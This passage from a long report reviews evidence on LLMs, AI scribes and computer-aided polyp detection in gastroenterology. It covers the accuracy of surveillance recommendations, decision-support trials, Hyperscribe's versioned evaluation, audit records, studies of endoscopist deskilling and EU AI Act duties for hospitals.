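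The system was right for 96 of 100 patients at one NHS trust and 93 of 100 at another. Most patients in such a group need no follow-up, so a program that always answered "no follow-up" would have been right for 63 of the 100 at the first trust. The nine patients due back in three years were the harder group. The system identified all nine but also put three other patients in that group.

Zecevic and colleagues then compared the system with the routine care 127 patients received in 2021. A gastroenterologist read each patient's full record and decided what the guideline required. Thirty-two patients belonged on a different pathway, for instance because of inflammatory bowel disease. Among the other 95, the system's interval was correct for 88 and the hospital's booking was correct for 75. The system would have brought three patients back too late or not at all, compared with 13 in routine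 care.

The comparison somewhat favours the system, because a waiting list or a patient's decision to put off the appointment can make a booking late, but neither affects software that only makes recommendations. The system also read only the latest reports, so it couldn't reliably recognise the 32 patients who needed something else, and a clinician would have to identify them. No doctor acted on its output, so the study doesn't show how people would use it.

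Hospitals can also use an LLM only to transfer information. In *Design and Implementation of an End-to-End AI-Driven Colonoscopy Recall Workflow*, Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 Turbo to move doctors' existing follow-up recommendations from old letters and reports into a new record system. They validated it on 326 notes against answers that two clinicians had agreed on.

### Drafting endoscopy reports

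LLMs have done much worse when they had to work from video. In *Large Language Model‐Driven Analysis and Report Generation of Endoscopy Videos*, Massimi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write reports from five complete recordings of examinations of the gullet, stomach and upper bowel. Five endoscopists rated each report. They judged the reports complete enough in 14 of 25 ratings and the descriptions of abnormalities adequate in four. The model found three of the 14 abnormalities that experts had identified.

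When the researchers used a version of the video with another AI system's markings on screen, the model found seven of the 14. But its accuracy in recognising the standard landmarks of the examination fell from 55% to 33%. A hospital that combines two AI products therefore needs to test them together.

The endoscopists also barely agreed with each other, scoring between 0.002 and 0.107 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Five videos are too few to establish how good the model is, and more videos alone wouldn't have been enough because the raters agreed so little.

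*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes two ways to grade free text more systematically. Graders can score it against a written list of what a good answer should contain, or split it into single statements and check each against a source. The grader may be a person or another LLM.

Many researchers instead measure how closely a draft's wording matches a human report, which is a poor guide to safety because a draft could match almost word for word and still leave out an important growth. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies of report writing across medical imaging and rated none of them at low risk of bias. They could not pool the results on missed and invented findings because researchers reported these too inconsistently.

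### Decision support in live care

Randomised trials in gastroenterology are scarce. KeAi's *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare* (2026) summarises a search that found 14 trials of LLMs in digestive diseases worldwide, of which only four had published results. Some of the planned trials have outcomes that are easy to measure. For example, *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* (Azmi, Jalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned test of a ChatGPT-based chatbot that helps patients prepare for colonoscopy. The outcome is how clean the bowel is.

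Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a much larger trial in primary care in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, it enrolled 9,691 patients, 28% of whom had a digestive complaint. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work of family doctors. About half had an LLM built into the electronic record, which read what they typed and automatically showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

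Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the LLM, but the result was compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the LLM group and 24 to the other.

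Family doctors who reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations were more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had the LLM. Better plans may have helped patients, but the trial was too small to detect a reduction in treatment failures of less than half. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. An earlier study of almost the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found no significant difference in how patients said they had fared.

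The officers' handling of the advice also limited the benefit. In 1,000 cases where the LLM had raised a red alert, the reviewers judged 92% of its advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases. In 716 cases, the reviewers thought the officer's decision to follow, partly follow or ignore it was unjustified. These clinicians in Kenya often failed to use good advice, which casts doubt on the argument by advocates of private chatbot use that a trained clinician can filter out bad answers. Specialists might do better.

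The LLM may also have improved the notes more than the care, because a reviewer who sees only the record may mistake better writing for better medicine. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two Nigerian clinics, was designed to avoid this problem. Health workers drafted a plan and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. Doctors who had examined and treated the same patients then compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The study also used laboratory tests as a check.

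### Trials of AI scribes

Researchers usually test AI scribes by asking whether they save time or reduce the strain on doctors. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six American health systems. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

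Randomised trials also show some relief. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* describes a trial of 238 doctors in 14 specialties, in which both scribes tested reduced doctors' self-reported workload. The evidence on time is less clear, as the review's pooled result from several studies was compatible with scribes either saving or adding time. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* reports a trial in which doctors spent about 9.5% less time on notes but had to correct clinically significant errors.

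Editing an LLM's draft can take as long as writing the document from scratch. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small randomised trial in Kyoto in which 17 doctors wrote documents for simulated patients. Those who edited LLM drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and took longer to finish referrals.

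An AI scribe could save time and still put mistakes in the record. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) note that scribe trials have mostly neglected note quality. They cite a study of LLM summaries in which the rate of invented content was only 1.47%, but nearly half of that content was clinically major.

### Hyperscribe: one scribe, seven tests

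Shah and colleagues tested the notes that Hyperscribe produces, and repeated the test each time the product changed. Hyperscribe, made by the American company Canvas Medical, listens to a consultation and turns it into entries in the patient's record. The study, published in April 2026, used 823 cases, 736 from real consultations and 87 synthetic.

1. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes that Hyperscribe had produced, and picked the best and the worst.
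2. The clinician wrote a scoring guide for that case, listing what a good note should contain and how much each item mattered. A note that met items worth 17 of 20 points would score 85%.
3. An LLM used the guide to score the best and worst notes three times each. The researchers accepted the guide only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest.
4. A second clinician repeated the process independently, which gave 1,646 guides in all.
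5. Each new version of Hyperscribe wrote ten notes per case, five with OpenAI models and five with Anthropic models, and the LLM scored them all against the guides.

| Version | Main change | Median score | A quarter of notes scored no higher than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | Stricter data format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
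| 4 | Instructions detected section by section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Latest underlying models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simpler steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The engineers' changes in versions 2 to 4 left the median score slightly lower than at the start. It then rose by 11.4 points in version 5, which introduced the newer models. A hospital that had validated version 4 would have had the wrong figure for version 5. Another update could make the notes worse, and the hospital would need to rerun the test to find out. Retesting was also useful for version 6, which cut running costs by an estimated 20–30%, because it confirmed that quality had not suffered.

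The clinicians spent 919 hours on the project, about 23 working weeks for one person. Most of that work doesn't have to be repeated to test another version. Once the guides exist, each new test costs about $3,600 in computing, so retesting after every update is affordable. A gastroenterology department would still want cases of its own, because the project's cases came from 35 specialties.

Canvas Medical's staff led the study and the company paid for it. The scores measure how well the notes matched the guides, and the study did not track patient outcomes. Some guides may reward trivial differences, since one clinician described looking for "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring rule. Also, if the supplier of the LLM that does the scoring changes the model, scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

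Feedback from live use revealed different problems. In one case the scribe recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team rewrote the instructions for telling speakers apart and changed the speech recognition service, and after that such complaints became rare. The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30% over three months, though there were only 107 comments, probably from the keenest users. The team also gives the unexplained mixing of one patient's data with another's as an example of a problem that needs longer investigation. A test that scores one consultation at a time would probably miss such a mix-up.

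### What published tests mean for a personal account

A doctor who reads that a chatbot did well in a study needs to know which version the researchers tested, what they tested it on, and whether the doctor's own chatbot is the same version. Acharya and colleagues' 94.6% figure is for GPT-4o as tested between 27 January and 3 February 2025, when they gave it the conclusions of both reports and the American guideline. The figure doesn't apply to a British gastroenterologist who asks a personal chatbot about two small adenomas today, because the version, the prompt, the patient information and the relevant guideline are all different.

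Some researchers make the comparison easier by testing the versions doctors can open themselves. Coskun, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability, Quality, and Readability of Freely Available Large Language Models*, put 24 questions about perforated ulcers to the free versions of five chatbots, and identified the ChatGPT version as GPT-5.3 Instant. That result, too, applies only while the free account runs that version. A hospital has more control when it runs the model on its own computers. Zecevic and colleagues ran a fixed copy of their model this way, and it stays the same until someone at the hospital replaces it.

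Doctors who use personal accounts can reasonably argue that a general model that did well in an earlier test may still be better than no help, because unaided practice is often poor. *Time trends in post-polypectomy surveillance guideline adherence* analysed more than 90,000 colonoscopies and found that, for polyps that require surveillance, only 51.9% of the recommended intervals were correct in late 2024. Newer models have also tended to do better than older ones, so an out-of-date score may well underestimate a current model. The patients and guidelines in these studies differ, but the gap is wide enough that a current model with the full reports and the right guideline would probably choose surveillance intervals more accurately than doctors do in ordinary practice.

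The reply is weaker for open-ended questions about a complicated patient, because researchers have much less evidence on how often doctors get these wrong unaided, or how often a chatbot would correct them. Doctors also have other sources of help. In the studies of follow-up intervals, the correct answers came from the guideline, so a doctor who has time to look up the interval may not need the chatbot.

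## Whether hospitals can audit AI use and detect loss of skill

A hospital can't check whether a tool helped its patients unless it knows when its doctors used it. CADe should be easier to track than a chatbot on a personal account, but the researchers in Melbourne could rely only on the nurses' memory.

### What the missing record hid in Melbourne

Rao and colleagues reviewed 1,022 colonoscopies by seven endoscopists, from the six months before the hospital introduced the software and the six months after.

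| Use of CADe, as the nurses recalled it | Endoscopists | ADR before (colonoscopies) | ADR after (colonoscopies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 64.2% (226) | 58.1% (267) |
| In 50–99% of procedures | 4 | 29.0% (393) | 41.9% (105) |
| Never | 1 | 23.6% (17) | 14.3% (14) |

Only the rise from 29.0% to 41.9% was statistically significant. Rao and colleagues conclude that CADe helped these four endoscopists even though they didn't always use it, and that the two constant users' ADRs were already too high to improve much. This is plausible, but the nurses' estimates can't confirm it. Of the four endoscopists' 105 later colonoscopies, between one and 52 took place with the software off. If the ADR rose just as much in those procedures, something other than the software was probably responsible. The four also performed far fewer colonoscopies than before, so their mix of patients may have changed.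 In screening and follow-up examinations alone, their ADR rose only from 47.0% to 50.0%.

The hospital's overall figures would have been even more misleading. Across all seven endoscopists, the ADR rose from about 41% to 52%. But the two with the highest detection rates performed 36% of the colonoscopies before the software was introduced and 69% afterwards. If the division of work had stayed the same, the overall rate would have reached only about 47%. Rao and colleagues adjusted for differences between endoscopists in their main analysis, but a chart of monthly totals would not show a manager that the division of work had changed.

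They also report that the two constant users more than doubled the average number of adenomas they found per patient, from 0.90 to 2.08. That result needs checking because, before CADe, the four partial users reportedly averaged more adenomas per patient (1.15) than the constant users, even though the share of their patients in whom they found any adenoma was less than half as large. For both figures to be right, the partial users must have found an average of about four adenomas in each patient with any, compared with only 1.4 for the constant users.

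### What a record of each colonoscopy should contain

The minimum audit record for CADe covers the product, the software version, whether CADe was on, the markers it drew, the endoscopist's response and the laboratory result. Recording whether CADe was on lets a hospital compare the same doctor's examinations with and without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists how often clinicians override a system among the things to monitor after deployment. A hospital can calculate that rate only if it records both the advice doctors followed and the advice they rejected.

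Current records contain only part of the information needed to audit AI use and detect loss of skill. The Melbourne team used the hospital's reporting software, Endobase. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists using Gastronet, Norway's national quality registry for endoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used endoscopy descriptions from four Polish centres in the ACCEPT trial.

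| | Melbourne hospital | Norwegian registry | Polish centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADe on or off | Nurses' memory | Not among the items the researchers list | Set automatically by date |
| Markers shown, and response | Not reported | Not among the items listed | Not reported |
| Polyps found | Yes | Whether any measured 5 mm or more | Yes |
| Laboratory result | Yes | Not needed for its main measure | Yes |
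| Time spent withdrawing the tube | Inconsistent | Yes, with gaps | No data |

The Norwegian researchers knew when CADe was in use because they had planned the study in phases. The registry would not have told them.

At the Polish centres, the date of an examination showed whether the doctor had help, because ACCEPT assigns CADe by the day. The Melbourne team couldn't determine this. Any hospital could copy this simpler method without buying a logging system, although it doesn't record markers or responses. It also means that some patients don't get CADe. Budzyń and colleagues consider this acceptable because colonoscopy with and without AI are both part of routine care, and the split between the guideline panels supports their view.

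CADe products can also collect more data than they used to. *Prospective validation of the first FDA-approved computer-aided quality (CAQ) assessment tool* (Brenner, Labaki and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GI Genius that measures withdrawal time, bowel preparation and whether the colonoscope reached the far end of the bowel. It compared these measurements with an independent review of the video in 110 colonoscopies. The measurements describe how well the doctor examined the bowel, but not which of the software's markers the doctor ignored.

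The shortage of records also limits national research. Muhammad Ali Butt, a gastroenterology fellow, said in GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) that the field did not clearly understand what happens when dozens of health systems use these tools routinely. His own analysis appeared to show that AI halved later cancers, but it lacked a proper comparison group. A reliable record of whether AI was on during each colonoscopy would have provided one.

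### Privacy and staff objections

An audit record has to identify the patient, but it can use a code instead of a name. Gastronet replaces names with a registration number linked to the patient, the endoscopist and the centre. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the registry is licensed by the data protection authority and doesn't need patients' consent, but patients receive written information and can opt out. Recording whether AI was on or off would add very little to what such a registry already holds about a patient. Video is more intrusive and takes far more storage, so a hospital could reasonably keep the short record for every examination and delete most recordings sooner.

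Doctors have more to lose than patients from a detailed log. If CADe marks a spot, the endoscopist ignores it, and a cancer later appears in the same part of the bowel, the log could make the endoscopist look negligent in a lawsuit, even though nearly all the markers that endoscopists ignore are false alarms. The log could also protect a doctor if it showed that the software had marked nothing there. Whether doctors accept the log will probably depend on who can see it and whether managers may use it to discipline them.

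The Norwegian endoscopists agreed to the use of their registry data, but those in Melbourne didn't know that anyone would compare their detection rates. Rao and colleagues count this as a strength. Secrecy may suit a one-off study, but a hospital can't run a permanent audit in secret. If doctors search more carefully because they know about the audit, patients benefit, although the figures may then make the software look more effective than it is.

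### The Polish evidence of deskilling

A record of when CADe was on is also necessary for detecting deskilling, the loss of a doctor's unaided ability after regular work with AI. The overall ADR can hide it. Suppose a unit starts at 28.4% without AI, then uses CADe in 80% of examinations and reaches 33.4% in those, while its unaided rate drops to 22.4%:

0.8 × 33.4 + 0.2 × 22.4 = 31.2

The unit's ADR would appear to have improved by almost three points, although its doctors had become clearly worse at working without the software. This loss of skill would matter when the equipment fails or when a doctor moves to a hospital without it.

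The unaided figures in this example come from the Polish study, in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four centres introduced CADe with those done in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The unaided ADR fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years.

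Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors come to rely on the software and then concentrate less when it is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when CADe was running. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes a comment in the same journal that called Budzyń and colleagues' study "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling.

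There are good reasons to doubt that deskilling explains the whole drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected ADR, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways they could not adjust for.

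In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Margaret Zhou of Stanford University adds that the researchers had no withdrawal times, so they couldn't check whether doctors were simply spending less time looking. She also says the starting adenoma detection rate (ADR) was low by American standards, which makes the result harder to apply in the United States.

The colonoscopies done with AI also give reason to doubt that deskilling explains the whole drop. Their ADR was 25.3% (186 of 734), which is also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the ADR would fall both with and without AI but remain higher with it, as happened here. If deskilling were the whole explanation, CADe would have made the centres worse overall, since their combined ADR after its introduction was only 24.0%. In the American veterans' hospitals,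 however, the ADR rose at the sites that received CADe. A change in patients most likely explains at least part of the Polish drop.

Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, suggesting that exposure to AI lowers doctors' performance in the unaided arm of randomised trials and so makes CADe look better than it is. Zhou replies that one would have to check in each trial whether the doctors in the unaided arm had also been using AI. The veterans' hospitals offer a partial test, because the comparison sites had not received the devices. The net gain was still about five points, so deskilling among the comparison doctors is unlikely to account for all of CADe's apparent benefit.

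The drop was also uneven, at 12.1 points in the centre with the highest starting rate and less than one point in the centre with the lowest. Without the centre that started highest, the combined rate at the other three fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance. Removing the most extreme centre after seeing the results is a little unfair, and the rate fell at all four. But a finding that depends so much on one centre needs to be repeated elsewhere.

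Even if the drop is real, the harm to patients may be small. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was nearly the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), so doctors probably missed mostly small adenomas. But small adenomas also account for most of CADe's benefit in trials, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss these misses while counting the same kind of adenoma as a benefit of the software.

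van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps may spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel, which CADe can't do. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the unaided skill, so they want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the software off. The idea is attractive, but the Polish figures give no sign that doctors found more adenomas by redirecting their attention. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

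### Norway and Japan

The Norwegian study is the best of the later tests. Seven inexperienced and six experienced endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had CADe, while they had it, and after the researchers removed it. Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before CADe | With CADe | After its removal |
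|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

CADe helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly from their starting point. For the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with the Polish ones, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That interval runs from roughly a five-point fall to a gain of two or three points. A large lasting loss is therefore unlikely, but the study does not rule out a moderate one.

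Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using CADe on other days, while the Norwegians no longer had it at all, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors have to work without AI again. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would not detect a decline limited to adenomas that small. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo co-wrote both papers, so they don't come from rival research groups.

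*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre in Japan for three years. The centre had installed CADe in half of its examination rooms, so the researchers could tell from the room whether a doctor had CADe available. They matched 2,356 colonoscopies with CADe to 2,356 without and plotted the results as a cumulative sum. If the target ADR were 25%, for example, such a chart might add 0.75 for each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma and subtract 0.25 for each one that doesn't. The line stays roughly level if the doctor is on target, and a lasting slope shows that performance has changed.

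Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with an ADR of at least 25% improved without CADe, and those who started lower showed no significant change. Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement, because people selected for high scores tend to score slightly lower the next time. But doctors can also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and the study had no comparison group that never used it.

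*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the Japanese study, calls the result reassuring but cautions that it comes from a single centre and that developers of the CADe system were on the research team. It also says the drop in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, which is wrong because that study included only experienced ones.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a British commentary, draws a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data. Doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the group without CADe, where the cancer rate was more than double that in the CADe group. The commentary suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. It argues convincingly that the difference is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but the rooms may have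 received different patients despite the matching. Invasive cancers are usually large and doctors rarely overlook them, so it is hard to believe that distraction made them miss half. In the pooled randomised trials, which assigned patients to CADe by chance, doctors found slightly more advanced growths with the software than without it.

Recent reviews show how limited this evidence is. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the studies inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Its search was not limited to endoscopy, so there is also little direct evidence on whether chatbots weaken doctors' judgement. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

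### How many colonoscopies it takes to detect a drop

Mori also led the group, including Kopylov, that wrote *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* for the European endoscopy society. It advises units to monitor measures such as the ADR before, during and after they introduce AI. This is sensible, but few doctors perform enough colonoscopies to tell a real change in their own ADR from chance.

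The formula that gave the size of a trial to count cancers also works here. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% at the 5% significance level, the number of colonoscopies in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776] ÷ 0.06² ≈ 820

The number depends heavily on the size of the fall.

| Fall from a starting ADR of 28.4% | Unaided colonoscopies needed in each period |
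|---|---|
| 3 points | about 3,420 |
| 6 points | about 820 |
| 10 points | about 280 |
| 15 points | about 110 |

A recent analysis at Northwestern University in Chicago covered about 18,600 colonoscopies that 55 physicians performed in 11 months, an average of roughly 370 a year each. At that rate, a physician would need more than two years before CADe was introduced, and another two years working entirely unaided afterwards, to reach 820 colonoscopies in each period. By then the patients, equipment and software would all have changed.

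Results from individual doctors show the same problem. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* covered three doctors at a rural American hospital. One of them, a family physician, had an ADR of 30.4% in 316 colonoscopies without CADe and 37.2% in 390 with it. This increase of nearly seven points was not statistically significant. The Norwegian study also seems to have been too small to analyze its groups separately. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the formula gives about 1,370.

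Small numbers also make it unfair to judge individual doctors. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 unaided colonoscopies each in the three months before CADe. If a doctor's true ADR stayed at 28.4% and the doctor performed 42 colonoscopies in each of two quarters, the measured rate would have a more than one in four chance of falling by six percentage points or more through luck alone. A manager who reprimanded every doctor with such a drop would reprimand many whose skill had not changed.

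Hospitals therefore have to pool their doctors' results, and most would have to pool with other hospitals too. They mainly lack unaided examinations performed after CADe arrives. In Melbourne, the four partial users performed at most 52 between them in six months, and at that rate the hospital would need nearly eight years to collect 820. The two constant users performed none, so the hospital couldn't tell from even a perfect log whether they had lost skill.

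Planned days without AI would help a great deal. With about 386 eligible colonoscopies every six months, as in Melbourne, a hospital that switched CADe off on half its days would reach the 820 unaided examinations needed in about two years. Ten hospitals of that size, each switching it off on one day in five, would together reach that number in about six months. In practice they would need somewhat more examinations, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. A national registry could count them if it added a field for whether CADe was on.

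A pooled average can stay level while individual doctors' detection rates change. Of the six experienced Norwegian doctors, three had lower detection rates after CADe and three had higher ones, but the numbers are too small to tell which changes were real. A cumulative-sum chart for each doctor might give an early hint of a large decline, but someone would still have to review the doctor's technique before drawing conclusions.

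### Using AI to measure colonoscopy quality

Reviewing technique by hand takes a long time, but AI might help with the audit itself. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes software that analyses the recording after a colonoscopy. It identifies when the tube reaches the beginning of the colon and when the doctor starts to withdraw it or removes a polyp. It uses these to calculate the withdrawal time, the number of polyps removed and how often the doctor used a cold snare, a wire loop that guidelines recommend for cutting off small polyps.

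For the 18,600 recordings, the software's withdrawal times closely matched those nurses noted. Rajesh Keswani, who led the work, says people could not feasibly measure some of the other items across this many recordings. The software's measurements of those items are therefore useful, but also harder to verify, because there are few human measurements to compare them with.

Withdrawal time alone can mislead. *Inspection time during colonoscopy withdrawal* (2025) explains that it includes washing, suction and polyp removal as well as the search for polyps. In Melbourne, the median length of the whole procedure rose from 18 to 23 minutes after CADe was introduced, and Rao and colleagues could not tell whether doctors were searching for longer or just removing more polyps. *Assessment of colonoscopy skill using machine learning to measure quality* describes an earlier version of the Northwestern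 software that addressed this problem by also measuring the time during withdrawal with a clear picture and the withdrawal time without polyp removal. In Poland, such measures could have shown whether doctors had started to hurry when the software was off.

Inspection times may also give an earlier warning than the ADR. The ADR records only whether a doctor found an adenoma in each colonoscopy, while inspection time is measured in minutes, so a change in a doctor's habits should be detectable after fewer procedures. But timing would not detect a doctor who looks for just as long and notices less, which is the kind of deskilling the eye-tracking experiment suggests.

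The software can't calculate an ADR from video alone, because only the laboratory can confirm that a polyp was an adenoma. Some recordings also won't show whether CADe was on, because a recorder that takes its signal directly from the camera stores the picture without the CADe markers. To audit CADe from its recordings, a hospital has to record the picture that the endoscopist saw.

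## What regulators and health authorities require

From August 2028, European hospitals will be legally required to keep the logs generated by AI devices such as computer-aided detection (CADe) systems, though lawmakers may remove this requirement before then. Regulators in the European Union, the United States and England require much more of the companies that make AI tools than of the hospitals that use them. Very few of these regulators' rules affect a doctor who asks a personal chatbot about a patient.

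### European Union: what applies now

Software that a company sells for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device under EU law. A CE mark indicates that a product meets European rules. Most of the CADe products that NICE assessed carry the mark in risk class IIa, and GI Genius is in the higher class IIb. For both classes, an independent organisation called a notified body has to examine the maker's quality system and technical file, including the clinical evidence, before the product can carry the mark.

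Makers must also keep collecting safety and performance data once a device is on sale. *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, calls this a core ongoing obligation and says that the EU's device database, EUDAMED, became mandatory in May 2026.

Device law places fewer duties on hospitals than on manufacturers. Hospitals are expected to follow the manufacturer's instructions, and national rules generally cover the reporting of serious incidents. A hospital that builds its own diagnostic software takes on some of a manufacturer's duties and must explain why no product on the market would be suitable.

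The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of rules. One rule, on staff training, already applies to every hospital that uses AI. It originally required hospitals to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened it in July 2026. Hospitals must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short online course might be enough to comply. Only 7.8% of gastroenterologists in the European survey had formal training in LLMs, and the weaker duty is unlikely to change that much.

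### European Union: the postponed duties

The AI Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. An AI device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, as it does for CADe. Makers of high-risk systems will have to meet standards on training data, logging, human oversight, transparency and robustness.

The hospital is the "deployer", the body that uses the system under its own authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions, provide competent human oversight, monitor how the system works, report risks and incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that an organisational chart won't prove oversight. A hospital would need to show who reviews the system, when that person must intervene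 and what happened when the system went wrong. For CADe, this evidence would largely show that use is institutional.

These duties were due to apply to devices from August 2027, but the July amendment moved the date back a year.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Staff training duty, since softened; bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
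| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law already does the same job |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for a separate list of uses, including emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices, on makers and hospitals |

Lawmakers gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Without the others, manufacturers would have had to guess what an assessor would accept.

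Even in 2028, the logging duty may not give hospitals the record they need. It covers only logs under the hospital's control, so it does little if only the manufacturer can read the CADe unit's log. Six months is also far too short for colonoscopy. The Dutch series of later cancers included patients diagnosed up to four years after their examination, and a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could tell almost none of them whether the software had been on. The Act does require hospitals to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which they should interpret as several years for CADe.

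Many units may remain exempt for longer, because the European Union amendment lets a maker keep selling a model without meeting the new requirements if it sold at least one unit before the deadline and the design doesn't change significantly. Retraining the software on more data might end the exemption, which could give makers a reason to delay improvements. For systems intended for public authorities, the Act sets a final date of August 2030, which may cover some public hospitals.

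The Commission's summary also mentions a duty to inform people about AI-assisted decisions. Article 26 limits that duty to the separate list of uses, so the duty won't normally cover a patient having a colonoscopy with CADe.

### Whether devices will stay under the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply to medical devices in their present form. Medical Device Network reports that on 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would remove devices from the Act's high-risk group. Lawmakers were already negotiating a separate amendment, which later postponed the duties. According to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, Parliament wanted that amendment to move the AI requirements into device law, while the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of rules. The Council's position prevailed, and the amendment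 moved the AI requirements only for machinery.

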